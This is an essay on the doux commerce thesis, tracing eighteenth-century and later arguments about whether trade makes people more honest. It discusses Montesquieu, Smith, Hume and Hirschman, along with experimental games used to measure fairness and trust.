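# The doux commerce thesis: do markets civilize conduct?

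## What does it mean to say that commerce civilizes conduct?

In 1748 the French political philosopher Montesquieu called it "almost a general rule" that gentle morals and trade occur in the same places, so that "everywhere that there is commerce, there are gentle morals" (*The Spirit of the Laws*, *Book Twenty*, 2024 edition). A few lines later he added that commerce causes this gentleness, because it "polishes and softens barbarian morals". The economist Albert Hirschman calls this line of thought the doux commerce thesis, from the French for "gentle commerce", and traces its history in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982).

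The thesis is that taking part in trade makes people's conduct gentler, more honest and more reliable. People who live by buying and selling learn to keep promises, pay on time, hold their tempers and look for terms that both sides can accept. These traits are an unintended by-product of trade, and Hirschman points out that they lead to more of it, because honest and orderly people make markets run more smoothly.

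Stated this loosely, the claim is hard to test because it combines several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Conduct and character

English translations of Montesquieu differ on this point. The 2024 edition has "gentle morals", while an older version, which appears in Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu thought that commerce improves manners*, has "agreeable manners". The French word *moeurs* covers both, but "morals" and "manners" have quite different meanings in English, since a trader can adopt good manners for customers and drop them after closing time.

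Conduct is what someone does under given incentives, and character is what the same person would do if nobody could ever find out about a dishonest act. A market might greatly improve conduct without changing character. Samuel Ricard, whose handbook of commerce first came out in 1704, moved from character to conduct within a sentence. In the passage that Hirschman quotes, the trader sees that he must be honest to succeed and so flees vice, "or at least his demeanor exhibits decency and seriousness", because he fears for his credit. A trader who flees vice has improved his character, but one who only looks decent has improved just his conduct, and only when his creditors can see him.

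Economists make the same distinction. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, separates an institution's effect on what people do from its effect on what they want. The test is whether the change also explains behaviour in situations quite unlike the one that produced it, as a changed preference would. If trade has improved merchants' characters, they should also be more honest with a lost wallet or a tax return, where no customer is at stake. If they were only responding to incentives, they should be honest with customers but otherwise no more honest than anyone else.

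Good conduct, even over a long time, does not necessarily produce good character. McRorie (2026), in *Markets and Moral Formation*, writes that market forces can, under certain conditions, encourage people to act ethically "and thus arguably to develop virtue, over time". The "arguably" is warranted, because something has to turn ethical conduct into virtue, and an account of trade that covers only incentives does not explain what does.

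### Whose conduct, and towards whom?

The thesis can also be about traders, whole societies or organizations. For traders, the thesis is that commerce makes them more honest than they would have been as farmers or soldiers. A thesis about a whole society also covers the many people who rarely sell anything. *Markets and Morals* (Movsesian 2018) discusses a society-wide version, in which markets promote tolerance, pluralism and cooperation among rival and even hostile groups. An organization's conduct can differ from its employees' character. A firm can deal honestly because it audits its branches and dismisses people who pad invoices, even if working there makes no one a better person. It can also employ decent people and still cheat its customers if the bonus scheme rewards cheating. So a finding about merchants does not settle anything about firms, and a difference between two societies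 might have little to do with merchants.

The thesis can also mean either that commerce makes people honest towards their trading partners or that it makes them decent towards everyone. A dyer may pay every supplier on time and still empty his vats into a river that villagers downstream, who buy nothing from him, drink from. The broader standard is moral universalism, which means treating strangers by the same moral standards as family or group members. Montesquieu made a narrower claim, that commerce produces a feeling for "exact justice" that rules out robbery but also discourages people from giving up their own interests for the sake of others.

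McRorie argues that "the market" can't be judged good or bad for character in general, because markets differ in design, and that the useful question is under what conditions they help or harm it. That seems right, and the conditions depend on how trade is supposed to affect character.

### Six mechanisms

The literature contains at least six answers, and writers often use several at once without saying so.

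Reputation is the most familiar mechanism. Traders stay honest because they fear losing customers who learn that they cheat. Another mechanism, selection, can make a market more honest without changing any individual trader. Honest traders prosper and dishonest ones fail, so after some years honest people make up a larger share of the market.

Habit begins as prudence, when someone deals honestly out of self-interest. After several thousand deals, they do so without asking whether it benefits them. An internalized norm is a rule that people follow for its own sake and feel guilt or shame for breaking, even when they are alone. Bowles describes how the market could foster both habits and internalized norms, since what starts as a response to circumstances can become, through exposure and repetition, a permanent reason for acting.

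Social ties are kinship, friendship, group membership and personal acquaintance between people who trade. People treat strangers less well than people they know, and those who trade regularly get to know each other. Finally, mutual dependence means that each side loses if the other comes to harm or leaves. A miller who sells to only one bakery has reason to want it to do well, whatever the miller thinks of the baker.

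An everyday case shows how much the choice matters. A customer buying a $6 brush hands over two $10 notes that have stuck together, thinking they are one. The shopkeeper notices, calls her back from the door and returns the extra $10. Each of the six mechanisms can explain what he did. In a second version of the case, she has already left, she will never miss the money, and nobody else saw.

| Mechanism | Why he returned the $10 | What he does if nobody can ever find out |
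|---|---|---|
| Reputation | She might have noticed at home and told her friends | Keeps it |
| Selection | He was always like this; the known cheats in the street have closed | Whatever he would have done before he kept a shop |
| Habit | He was holding out the note before he had thought about it | Runs after her with a small sum; may waver over a large or unusual one |
| Internalized norm | Keeping it would be stealing, and he would be ashamed | Runs after her, even after thinking it over |
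| Social ties | She is his neighbour | Returns a neighbour's money, perhaps not a stranger's |
| Mutual dependence | She runs the workshop that makes his brushes | Returns it only if her loss would come back to hurt him |

Some of these entries need a gloss. Selection looks as though it should fill the street with honest people, but customers can desert only the cheats they catch. A shopkeeper who cheats when it is safe, and only then, keeps his customers and pockets the difference. Selection by lost trade therefore removes careless cheats and spares careful ones, and it cannot tell a careful cheat from an honest man. (If apprentices copy the shopkeepers who survive, then somebody has changed, and the mechanism has become habit or norm.)

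Mutual dependence is easy to confuse with reputation because self-interest drives both. Reputation restrains a shopkeeper only if the customer would find out she had been cheated. Mutual dependence can work even if she never learns the cause of her loss, as long as that loss hurts the shopkeeper too. Taking ten dollars from a customer will seldom have that effect, but taking a thousand from a workshop close to bankruptcy might.

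Habit and internalized norms lead to the same conduct on an ordinary day, but to different conduct when the sum is large, the situation is new, or honesty has been unprofitable for a long time.

Kant has a similar example. In Velleman's retelling, one shopkeeper gives correct change to attract customers, while another would prefer to shortchange them and refrains only because it is forbidden. For Kant, only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth. The difference matters even to people who reject that view, because the first shopkeeper might cheat a customer who cannot count her change.

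The difference matters in a new way for AI-run firms, in which AI systems make most of the decisions with little or no human involvement. Lost sales would hurt such a firm as they would any other, but software may have no counterpart to shame, upbringing or friendship. Whether markets would keep AI-run firms honest therefore depends a good deal on which mechanisms have kept people honest.

### Four games that measure fairness and trust

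Watching shopkeepers in empty shops is difficult, so much of the modern evidence comes from experimental games, in which volunteers divide real money in short, artificial exchanges. Four games matter most. The rules below for the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games follow *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010), which set the sum at one day's local wage. The descriptions here use $100 to make the arithmetic easier. The players are anonymous to one another and play once.

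In the dictator game, Player 1 receives $100 and decides how much of it to give to Player 2. Player 2 cannot respond, so Player 1 has no tactical reason to give anything, and a purely selfish player gives nothing. Researchers usually interpret a gift as altruism or fairness towards a stranger. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, add that a dislike of inequality or a wish to comply with a norm may also contribute.

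The ultimatum game gives Player 2 a veto. Player 1 offers, say, $20 out of the $100. If Player 2 accepts, Player 1 keeps $80 and Player 2 gets $20; if Player 2 refuses, both get nothing. In the version that Henrich and colleagues used, Player 2 decides before hearing the offer whether to accept or refuse each possible amount, in steps of $10. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so refusing one shows a willingness to give up money to punish unfairness. A generous offer may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of a refusal, so researchers often run the dictator game as well, to see how much people give when they have no refusal to fear.

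The third-party punishment game adds a bystander. Player 1 again divides $100 with a powerless Player 2, while Player 3 receives $50 and may spend $10 of it to fine Player 1 $30. Suppose Player 1 gives away $10. If Player 3 punishes, Player 1 ends with $60 instead of $90, Player 3 ends with $40 instead of $50, and Player 2 still has $10. Player 3 loses nothing from the unfair division and gains nothing by punishing it, so the fine measures how willing people are to pay to enforce a norm on someone else's behalf. As in the ultimatum game, Player 1's gift reflects both fairness and fear of punishment.

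The trust game, from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, is the closest of the four to a business deal. In the standard version, both players start with money, say $100 each. The investor sends any part of hers to the trustee, and the experimenter typically triples it. If she sends $60, the trustee receives $180 and holds $280. He may then return any amount. If he returns $90, she finishes with $130 and he with $190, so both gain. If he returns nothing, she is left with $40. The amount returned measures trustworthiness and the amount sent measures trust, though Bartoš and Levely warn that the amount sent also reflects altruism and appetite for risk. Ashraf and colleagues (2006) observe in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that trustworthiness never pays in money in a single round, so a trustee who returns something must have another reason.

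The design of the games determines which mechanisms they can detect. Berg and colleagues designed theirs to exclude binding contracts, the threat of punishment and reputations built through repeated play. Anonymity also removes social ties. Henrich and colleagues argue that players who know nothing about each other fall back on their local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. A trustee with $280 in front of him is therefore in much the same position as the shopkeeper with the second note, and the amount he returns is evidence about character, as is the dictator's gift. Offers in the ultimatum and third-party games are weaker evidence, because a player can lose money by being mean.

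The dictator game has two weak points. First, the players have to believe they are anonymous, and some may suspect that the experimenter is judging them, in which case concern for reputation still has a small influence. Second, the rules let the dictator keep his $100, whereas the shopkeeper's extra $10 belongs to the customer. Giving away some of the $100 is therefore closer to generosity than to honesty, and Montesquieu's "exact justice" does not require it.

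## How did Montesquieu and the Scottish philosophers think commerce changed people?

Eighteenth-century writers often asserted that commerce civilizes people but seldom explained how. *Après et avec Hirschman* (Skornicki and Debray, 2019) treats the idea as a commonplace that only some philosophers developed into an argument, and finds it as early as 1675 in a manual for merchants by Jacques Savary. The word made the idea easy to accept, because "commerce" also meant company and conversation. Montaigne had used it for love and friendship, so a reader could agree that commerce was gentle without thinking about trade.

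The fullest explanation Hirschman could find is the passage on credit in Samuel Ricard's handbook, which starts from the trader's need for other people's trust. Much business ran on bills of exchange, written orders to pay a sum at a later date, usually in another city. A merchant could pass a bill on by signing it. Trivellato (2016), in *Between Usury and the "Spirit of Commerce"*, explains that these bills gave credit without collateral and that people accepted them on the signers' reputations. A merchant with a doubtful reputation would soon have trouble paying for anything. He therefore had reason to be careful with everyone, including, in the handbook's words, "future acquaintances", and so a haughty man became "supple, bending and serviceable". In the handbook, even a show of decency is a gain, because it spares society a scandal.

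The date of this passage is uncertain. Hirschman took it from the 1781 edition of Ricard's *Traité général du commerce*. According to the library record for that edition, a "M. de M**", probably Thomas Antoine de Marien, had entirely rewritten the book on a new plan and considerably enlarged it. Ricard may have written the lines on credit in 1704, or an editor may have added them long after Montesquieu.

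### Montesquieu on nations, individuals and princes

Montesquieu opens Book XX with a different reason, unrelated to credit. He says that trade spread knowledge of how other nations live, that people compared their own customs with foreign ones, and that "great goods" followed. The philosopher Céline Spector, in an entry for an online Montesquieu dictionary, connects this with his remark elsewhere in the book that knowledge makes people gentle and that only prejudice leads them to abandon humanity. If he was right, the change goes deeper than the manners of Ricard's trader, since a man who has lost a prejudice has lost it in private too. But the good comes from contact with foreigners, which people can also get in other ways and which purely local trade doesn't provide.

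His second reason is that trade encourages peace by making two nations depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. In Spector's account, a negotiator has to consider what the other side wants, whereas in war one side's gain is the other's loss. She also quotes an earlier work in which Montesquieu argues that a state trying to grow by ruining its neighbour usually weakens itself too.

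Montesquieu did not think commerce had this effect everywhere. England was the great trading nation of his day, and he described a nation like it as "sovereignly jealous", more pained by the prosperity of others than pleased by its own. A trading country wants rich customers and poor competitors, but the same neighbour can be both a customer and a competitor.

Montesquieu says that commerce does not unite individuals as it unites nations. Where people care only for trade, he writes, citing Holland in a footnote, they put a price on every human action, even the small services that ordinary humanity requires. Their "exact justice" makes them insist on every penny. He also says that hospitality is rare in commercial countries but flourishes among bandits. A traveller is less likely to be robbed in a trading town, but he has to pay for a meal that bandits might give him for free.

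Montesquieu thought commerce softens barbarous morals but corrupts pure ones, so its effect depends on where a people starts. Readers who quote only his sentence about gentle morals leave out the corruption. As evidence for it, he cites Caesar's remark that the Gauls near the trading city of Marseille, who had once always beaten the Germans, had become inferior to them.

Book XXI adds an argument about rulers. Medieval princes had enriched themselves by seizing the property of Jewish merchants. According to Montesquieu, the Jews then invented the bill of exchange, which let merchants move wealth across borders on paper. A prince who confiscated goods now drove away the money he wanted, so he had to govern more moderately than he would have chosen. The argument does not depend on princes becoming less greedy, only on their understanding that confiscation would make them poorer.

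Trivellato shows that this history is wrong. No single person or group invented bills of exchange, and the story of their Jewish origin is a legend, which a Bordeaux lawyer named Estienne Cleirac was probably the first to print, in 1647, in a text full of hatred of Jews. The reasoning holds without the legend, because money that can leave a country restrains its prince no matter who first found a way to move it. But this protects only people whose wealth is mobile, not a peasant whose wealth is his land. Spector notes that Montesquieu thought commerce could help a moderate state stay moderate but could not reform a despotic one; Russia wanted to leave despotism behind but couldn't, because its laws were incompatible with the financial dealings that trade requires.

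Others adapted these arguments. The Scottish economist James Steuart argued in 1767 that the complexity of a modern economy restrains rulers, and he compared such an economy to a watch that breaks under any but the gentlest hand. The historian William Robertson repeated Montesquieu almost word for word, as Hirschman observes, but he also pointed to a class of citizens inside each country whose own interest makes them guardians of the peace. Condorcet thought the spirit of commerce and industry opposed violence and turmoil because these "cause wealth to flee". Thomas Paine dropped Montesquieu's main reservation, writing in *The Rights of Man* (1792) that commerce makes individuals as well as nations useful to each other, and so more cordial. He thought it had done more for universal civilization than anything else that does not flow directly from moral principles.

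Eighteenth-century French writers who praised trade as a bond between strangers sometimes portrayed Jews as driving long-distance commerce, but according to Trivellato they did not discuss whether Jews belonged to the society that commerce was creating. When France debated equal rights for Jews in 1790 and 1791, the idea of gentle commerce did not provide a consistent argument for them. Praise of commerce was also less general than the quotations suggest. In *Commerce and Its Discontents in Eighteenth-Century French Political Thought*, Terjanian finds that the French were ambivalent about commerce and well aware of slavery, piracy and monopoly.

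### Hume on company and conversation

In *Of Refinement in the Arts* (1752), the Scottish philosopher David Hume answered moralists who blamed luxury for the fall of Rome by arguing that "industry, knowledge, and humanity" rise together. He thought steady work keeps people occupied and makes their minds more active. Active minds turn to many subjects, so he did not expect a nation ignorant of astronomy to weave perfect woollen cloth. People with knowledge want to share it, so they move to cities, join clubs and dress to be looked at, and men and women mix more easily. Hume thought this inevitably makes them more humane, "from the very habit of conversing together".

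Buying and selling play little direct part in Hume's account. Trade and manufacture pay for the towns and the leisure, and people grow gentler by spending time in company. His version is therefore broader than Ricard's, since it covers the merchant's wife and the lawyer as well as the merchant, but the effect is harder to credit to markets, because a court or a university town might produce it too. Hume does not claim that commerce cures greed. He thinks a porter wants money for bacon and brandy as much as a courtier wants it for champagne, and that nothing restrains the love of money except "a sense of honour and virtue", which he expects to be most common in educated ages.

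Hume extends the argument to politics. Skilled governments learn that harshness provokes rebellion. Factions grow less bitter, and soldiers treat the enemy better after battle. Tradesmen and merchants are too independent to submit like peasants and have no hope of dominating others like barons. They therefore "covet equal laws" to protect what they own.

His evidence is thin. He sensibly proposes to compare nations living at the same time instead of praising dead ancestors, but his comparison is only an assurance that everyone would feel safer with a French or English gentleman than with a Moor or a Tartar. He says that Poland, which was poor in arts and manufactures, was the most corrupt country in Europe, yet he attributes the apparent growth of corruption in refined England chiefly to English liberty. This is a weak test of his argument, because he counts corruption in Poland as support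 and explains it away in England.

### Smith on merchants and ambassadors

Adam Smith's version is the most precise of all, and he never published it. It comes from his lectures at Glasgow, which survive in notes that students took in the 1760s and which AdamSmithWorks publishes as *Of Police*. ("Police" then meant the lesser business of government, including public safety and cheap food.)

Smith told his students that wherever commerce arrives, "probity and punctuality always accompany it", meaning that people deal honestly and fulfil their agreements on time. He considered the Dutch, the most commercial people in Europe, the most faithful to their word. The English came some way behind them, followed by the Scots, with the remote parts of Scotland last. Smith attributed this pattern to self-interest rather than national character. He thought self-interest was as deeply rooted in the English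 as in the Dutch, and that they differed because the Dutch made deals more often.

Smith argued that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts in a day would lose more by merely appearing to be a cheat than he could gain by cheating one neighbour. But someone who deals rarely may gain more from one smart trick than he will ever lose from a bad name. Smith's example was ambassadors, who he said are much less honest than merchants and even take pride in their small deceptions, because nations negotiate with one another only two or three times in a century. France, he said, had had a bad name in Britain since the reign of Louis XIV and had suffered no harm from it. If states had to negotiate once or twice a day, they would be as careful as shopkeepers. Economists have since given this reasoning a mathematical form.

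Smith and Montesquieu thus reach nearly opposite conclusions about whose conduct commerce improves. Montesquieu thought it united nations but left individuals haggling. Smith thought it made individuals reliable, but he saw no such improvement in how nations kept faith with each other. These views are compatible because the two men had different mechanisms in mind. A nation may avoid war with another because it needs its wool, and still lie when negotiating treaties. They differ more sharply on the temper of the individual trader. Montesquieu's trader insists on his due, while Smith's prudent dealer would rather give up money he has a right to than arouse suspicion.

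Smith's lectures on apprenticeships also contain a case in which cheating would stay hidden. A buyer cannot inspect a large piece of cloth himself and must rely on the stampmaster, the official who certified it. Daily trade therefore does little to expose a weaver whose cloth has hidden faults.

Smith also had no count of broken contracts, in Holland or anywhere else. The Dutch may have had better courts, which could explain some of what he credited to frequent dealing. He knew that courts mattered, and said elsewhere in the same lectures that early law gave no redress for agreements that were not concluded on the spot, and that little large-scale trade could take place without enforceable contracts.

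Near the start of the lectures, Smith made a separate argument about crime. He said that Paris had volumes of police regulations and a killing almost every night, while London, a larger city, had two or three such rules and three or four killings a year. He blamed the many servants in noble households, who had no livelihood once their masters dismissed them. In Glasgow, where hardly anyone kept more than one servant, several years could pass without a capital crime. Smith concluded that "nothing tends so much to corrupt mankind as dependency", and that commerce cures it by offering ordinary people wages good enough to make highway robbery foolish.

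He means the one-sided dependency of a retainer on his lord, not the mutual need of a buyer and a seller. His former student John Millar emphasized this difference in *The Origin of the Distinction of Ranks*, arguing that as manufactures and trade spread, working people came to depend less on the favour of superiors and began to act more freely. The comparison of the two cities is weak evidence, since they differed in many ways besides their employment of footmen.

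### From prudence to habit

So far, Smith's dealer is honest because honesty is profitable. The lecture briefly adds that when most people are merchants, they "bring probity and punctuality into fashion". Someone who follows a fashion does what the people around him do and approve of, and no longer calculates what he would lose by each lie. A cheat now loses the respect even of people who would never have bought from him.

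Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) explains how this could change a person. People want others to approve of them, so they learn to see themselves from outside and to restrain their anger or grief to a level that an onlooker can share. Strangers teach this better than friends do, because strangers make fewer allowances. With enough practice, people no longer need a real onlooker because they carry an imagined one, whom Smith calls the impartial spectator, and they come to want to deserve praise as well as to receive it. They also draw general rules from the conduct they have seen others admire or detest, and they feel bound by those rules when tempted. Smith says that a man who has practised long enough adopts the spectator's sentiments rather than merely pretending to have them.

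Hume had described a similar shift from self-interest to morality in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). People first keep promises because it is in their interest. They then come to feel that keeping promises is morally right, which gives them a second reason to do it, and parents and politicians strengthen that feeling.

A life in trade would supply plenty of practice, since it involves many deals, mostly with people who are not friends, and each requires civility and a kept promise. This is the best eighteenth-century account of how commerce could shape character, but readers have to assemble it from several books. When Smith describes the school of self-command in the *Theory*, he has in mind the hardships of war and the injustice of political faction more than shopkeeping. In a chapter he added in 1790, he says that tradesmen's success depends on their neighbours' good opinion and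 that honesty is nearly always the best policy for them, which is again an argument from prudence. Montesquieu's modern readers fill the same gap. The Fraser Institute's *Montesquieu on Commerce* credits him with the view that commerce instils "moral habits", but in Book XX he writes of a sentiment of exact justice without explaining how anyone acquires it.

Repetition can make bad practices habitual as well as good ones, a weakness in the argument from habit that none of them dwells on. A grocer who has given short weight for twenty years also does it without thinking. Something else, usually fear for his reputation, has to make him deal honestly often enough for it to become a habit. If customers punish only the cheating they notice, he may form the habit of being honest only when someone is watching. Smith's imagined spectator solves this problem because he is always watching. Whether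 ordinary trade leads people to imagine this spectator is an empirical question that neither the lectures nor the *Theory* settles.

### Doubts at the time

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that polite society taught people to hide what they were. His *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) argues that once people need one another's help and business, being and seeming become two different things. Ricard's handbook was content for a trader to appear decent, but Rousseau saw the disguise itself as the injury. He also attacked the idea that trade joins people's interests, arguing that the wreck of any ship at sea would be good news to some merchant. He answered the objection that everyone gains by serving others by saying this would be fine if they did not gain even more by harming them. Smith's example of the frequent dealer is one answer to Rousseau, but it applies only where the harm is discovered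 and falls on someone whose business matters to the dealer.

Adam Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher, feared that commerce would dissolve the ties between people. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) he described man in a commercial state as "a detached and a solitary being", who deals with his fellows as he does with his cattle and his soil, for the profit they bring. Hume, however, had seen the same towns fill with clubs. Both could be right if they were describing different hours of the day or different classes. The people in Hume's drawing rooms had leisure, while Ferguson was also thinking of workshops in which men served as parts of an engine.

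Smith himself raised the most damaging doubts. Immediately after praising probity in his lectures, he turned to the "inconveniences" of a commercial spirit. He thought a worker who spends his life making the seventeenth part of a pin has few ideas about anything else. A boy in Birmingham could earn threepence or sixpence a day at six or seven, so his parents sent him to work instead of school, and he grew up with nothing to do in his free time but drink. Smith also thought commerce weakened courage. Hume had denied this, citing the bravery of the French and the English, but Smith pointed to 1745, when four or five thousand Highlanders marched into England and met no resistance from the inhabitants.

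*The Wealth of Nations* (1776) shows more plainly how commerce can harm character. Smith writes that a man who repeats a few simple operations all his life becomes incapable of tender feeling, and so of judging many of the ordinary duties of private life. Such a man can hardly consult an impartial spectator. Smith adds that a labourer who moves from a village to a great city sinks into obscurity, where nobody watches his conduct and he is likely to neglect it himself. A pin-maker makes none of the twenty contracts a merchant might make in a day, and he may live among people who don't know his name. Smith's argument that commerce encourages probity therefore applies to dealers, and to the rest of a commercial society only as far as others follow the fashion dealers set. He proposed schooling at public expense to remedy the numbing of the mind, which suggests that he did not expect the market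 to repair it.

### Where the arguments fall among the six mechanisms

| Mechanism | Who relied on it | Where it was open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Ricard's handbook; Smith's lectures on frequent dealing | Hidden faults; people who seldom deal |
| Selection | Nobody clearly | |
| Habit | Hume on conversation; Smith on self-command | Repetition fixes bad practice as well |
| Internalized norm | Hume on promises; Smith's impartial spectator | Numbing work; the obscurity of cities |
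| Social ties | Hume's clubs and company | Ferguson's solitary trader |
| Mutual dependence | Montesquieu on nations; Robertson; Paine | Jealousy between rivals; Rousseau's shipwreck |

These writers did not consider selection, in which markets drive cheats out of business and leave more honest traders behind, because they were interested in how commerce changes a person. Smith says a trader who cheats will lose business, but his point is that the trader foresees this loss and so behaves honestly.

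Montesquieu's example of princes and merchants fits the table only loosely, because the dependence between them may not be fully mutual. A ruler loses if the merchants leave, but a merchant who holds his wealth in bills of exchange may lose very little by going, and his ability to leave restrains the ruler.

Two of the arguments fit none of the six headings. Montesquieu's comparison of customs works through knowledge, and requires only that people meet foreigners or hear about them. Smith's argument about crime requires only that honest work pay better than robbery, which might be true in a prosperous farming country with few great households and hardly any merchants.

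## Why did later writers argue that markets use up the morals they depend on?

In the nineteenth century, the numbed factory worker whom Smith had worried about became a familiar figure, and praise of gentle commerce grew rarer. Hirschman attributes this decline in praise to the Industrial Revolution. Commercial expansion had long been violent, but mostly in Africa, Asia and America. Now Europeans saw the havoc at home, as new products undercut traditional ones, labourers were displaced and old skills lost their value. People described this new force as wild, blind and relentless, which conflicted with the idea that commerce was gentle. The older view survived mainly in remarks about foreign trade. John Stuart Mill, for example, wrote in 1848 that contact with people unlike oneself was one of the main sources of progress.

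Skornicki's *La deuxième vie du doux commerce* (2019) objects that this eclipse was only partial. In France after Napoleon, the economist Jean-Baptiste Say, the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon and the liberal writer Charles Dunoyer transferred the claim from commerce to industry, by which they meant productive work of every kind. Saint-Simon and Dunoyer reasoned that people seek power over others mainly to live off their labour, so they have less reason to plunder once they can get plenty by mastering nature. Dunoyer thought the spirit of industry would bring peace between individuals as well as nations, whereas Montesquieu had expected commerce to unite only nations.

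The poverty of industrial workers made the doux commerce thesis hard to believe. Dunoyer put much of the blame on the workers for having too many children. Saint-Simon's followers blamed competition, especially after the silk workers of Lyon revolted in 1831, and called competition a new form of murderous war. They still hoped for peaceful industry, but through conscious organization instead of free competition. In Britain, meanwhile, Richard Cobden's campaign against tariffs on imported grain revived the thesis.

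Skornicki is right that Hirschman dates the end of the thesis too early, but the version that survived in France was mostly a theory of peace. Its model was a workshop with a chief and subordinates rather than two traders striking a bargain, and it did little to explain why a merchant would be honest with a customer. Hirschman's account holds up better on honesty in trade.

### Burke's objection

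The politician Edmund Burke had already attacked the thesis on different grounds in 1790. His *Reflections on the Revolution in France* argued that European civilization had for ages depended on "the spirit of a gentleman, and the spirit of religion". Nobles and clergy had kept learning alive through centuries of war, and trade and manufacture had grown under the same protection. He thought economists who treated commerce as the source of civilization had mistaken an effect for a cause, and he warned that commerce might decay if the nobility and the church fell.

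Burke also thought that law needs the support of affection and manners. Without them, he wrote, people would obey only out of fear or private interest, and would see "nothing but the gallows" at the end of every avenue.

Burke's argument is about the origins of commerce. In these pages he accuses revolutionaries of destroying the old manners, and he does not claim that trade wears them away. He also admits it is "not easy to say" how much of Europe's prosperity came from its old manners, but he presumes their effect was good.

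Law & Liberty's *Is It Really Commercial Activity that Civilizes?* revives the objection, citing Russia after communism. Reformers introduced markets into a country without a tradition of dealing fairly with strangers, and new oligarchs bought public assets for far less than they were worth. This is evidence against the idea that markets quickly produce honesty by themselves. It is weaker evidence for Burke's view, because Russia in the 1990s also had weak courts and unsettled property rights, and either could explain the looting even if inherited virtue played no part.

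Even if good manners came before trade, trade might still keep them going. Wright gives roughly this reply in *Is Commerce Good for the Soul?* (2018). He concedes that most studies show only that markets and morals go together, but argues that markets reinforce the moral conduct they grew out of by making it valuable. A critic who wants to refute him has to show that trade damages the morals it grew out of.

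### The self-destruction thesis

Hirschman calls this further claim the self-destruction thesis. In full, it has four steps:

1. Markets need people who tell the truth, keep promises and refrain from taking every advantage, since no contract or inspector can cover everything.
2. People learned these virtues from religion and from communities older than the market.
3. Living by trade teaches people to look after their own interests. This attitude spreads into the rest of life and weakens the churches and communities that taught the virtues.
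4. The market does not replace what it wears away, so business becomes harder to conduct.

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels supplied much of the third step when they argued, in the *Communist Manifesto* and other early writings, that capitalism corrodes love, family and patriotism and reduces social bonds to money. Conservatives had complained of this long before, including Lord Bolingbroke and his circle in the 1730s and the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who in 1817 blamed England's distress on an "Overbalance of the Commercial Spirit". At first nobody thought this moral loss would endanger capitalism itself. Marx expected capitalism to fall because of declining profits, recurring crises and a combative working class, so he did not need moral decay to explain its fall.

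The economist Joseph Schumpeter added that capitalism undermines its own support. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that it trains people to question what justifies institutions, first monarchy and the papacy and then private property. Hirschman answers that societies also act to preserve themselves, and points to factory laws, social security and government measures against slumps. Schumpeter's argument also concerns loyalty to the system more than honesty within it, and a clerk who doubts that anyone should own the shop may still be honest with customers.

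Max Horkheimer, a leading member of the Frankfurt School of social theorists, explained why the inherited morals might be impossible to renew. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), he argued that people once expected to discover through reason which ends were worth pursuing, such as justice or equality. In a society ruled by self-interest, they use reason only to find the means to ends they already have. In his view, the old ideals have lost their foundation, and civilized society has been "living on the residue" of them. If he is right, people can still show that honesty often serves their interests, but they no longer have a convincing argument for being honest when it doesn't.

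In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch brought the earlier arguments together under the heading of capitalism's "depleting moral legacy" and explained where the loss of these morals would cause problems. As economies develop, he argued, they need more cooperation and more collective goods, but self-interest makes both harder to secure. They also need officials who manage the economy for the general good. A system that runs on self-interest cannot produce such people, so it relies on those who still hold older values. Hirsch also thought that truthfulness, trust and restraint rest to a considerable extent on religious belief, which the market's individualistic and rationalistic outlook undermines.

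Hirsch also blamed the anonymity and mobility of industrial society. These may be a separate cause from markets, since a large city can make people anonymous under almost any economic system, as it did Smith's labourer.

Hirschman notes that the argument nearly disappeared during the long boom after the Second World War and returned with the troubles of the 1970s. By then its supporters could also draw on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both end up worse off if they both cheat than if neither does. Pure self-interest should therefore have led to disaster, and since it had not, people must have been following some norm of cooperation. This reasoning does not show that the norm was older than the market or that it was now under threat. The norm might have come from repeated dealing rather than from a church or a village.

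This argument also does more damage to some explanations of how markets civilize conduct than to others. Hirsch and Horkheimer describe the loss of internalized norms and, to some extent, of social ties. A trader who is honest because he fears losing customers doesn't need religion to keep him honest, so he can stay honest after inherited morals are gone. If Hirsch is right, cheating should grow first where customers cannot detect it.

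### Durkheim and Simmel

The sociologist Émile Durkheim took a middle position in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). He agreed with the critics that self-interest is a poor bond, writing that it brings people together for only a few moments and that nothing is less constant. But he thought that dealings between people who do different kinds of work create obligations that outlast the exchange, including "duties which we did not intend to assume". For instance, a roofer who finds a rotten beam has some obligation to mention it, even if he agreed only to replace the tiles. Durkheim thought these duties hold a commercial society together more than the bargains themselves do.

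Hirschman complains that Durkheim never explained concretely how such solidarity arises. Durkheim stopped relying on it and turned to moral education and political action.

Georg Simmel focused on how competition affects the customer, while most writers noticed the hostility between competitors. Two bakers who want the same customer both have to find out what she likes, approach her and adapt to her. Simmel wrote that competition often achieves "what usually only love can do", because it leads the seller to guess what someone wants before she knows it herself.

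Close attention to another person's wishes doesn't require goodwill, since a swindler also studies his victim's wishes, often more carefully than an honest dealer would. Simmel comes closer to the doux commerce thesis when he argues that credit and the division of labour require and encourage truthfulness.

### Hirschman's map of the dispute

Hirschman finds almost no trace of the thesis in the professional writing of economists who favoured markets, though they might have preserved it. They thought it too vague to measure, and they accepted social disruption in the short run for the sake of long-run gains. His main explanation is that their own theory kept them from making the argument.

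Economists make their strongest claims about efficiency for perfect competition, in which many anonymous buyers and sellers accept the going price and have perfect information. Such traders never have to bargain, complain, adjust to each other or meet again. They also don't need to be honest, since the buyer already knows every fault in the goods. A farmer who sells wheat on a large exchange comes close to this. A tailor argues with his customer about the sleeves and sees him again next year. If trade creates trust and sociability, it does so in markets like the tailor's, which economists treated as defective.

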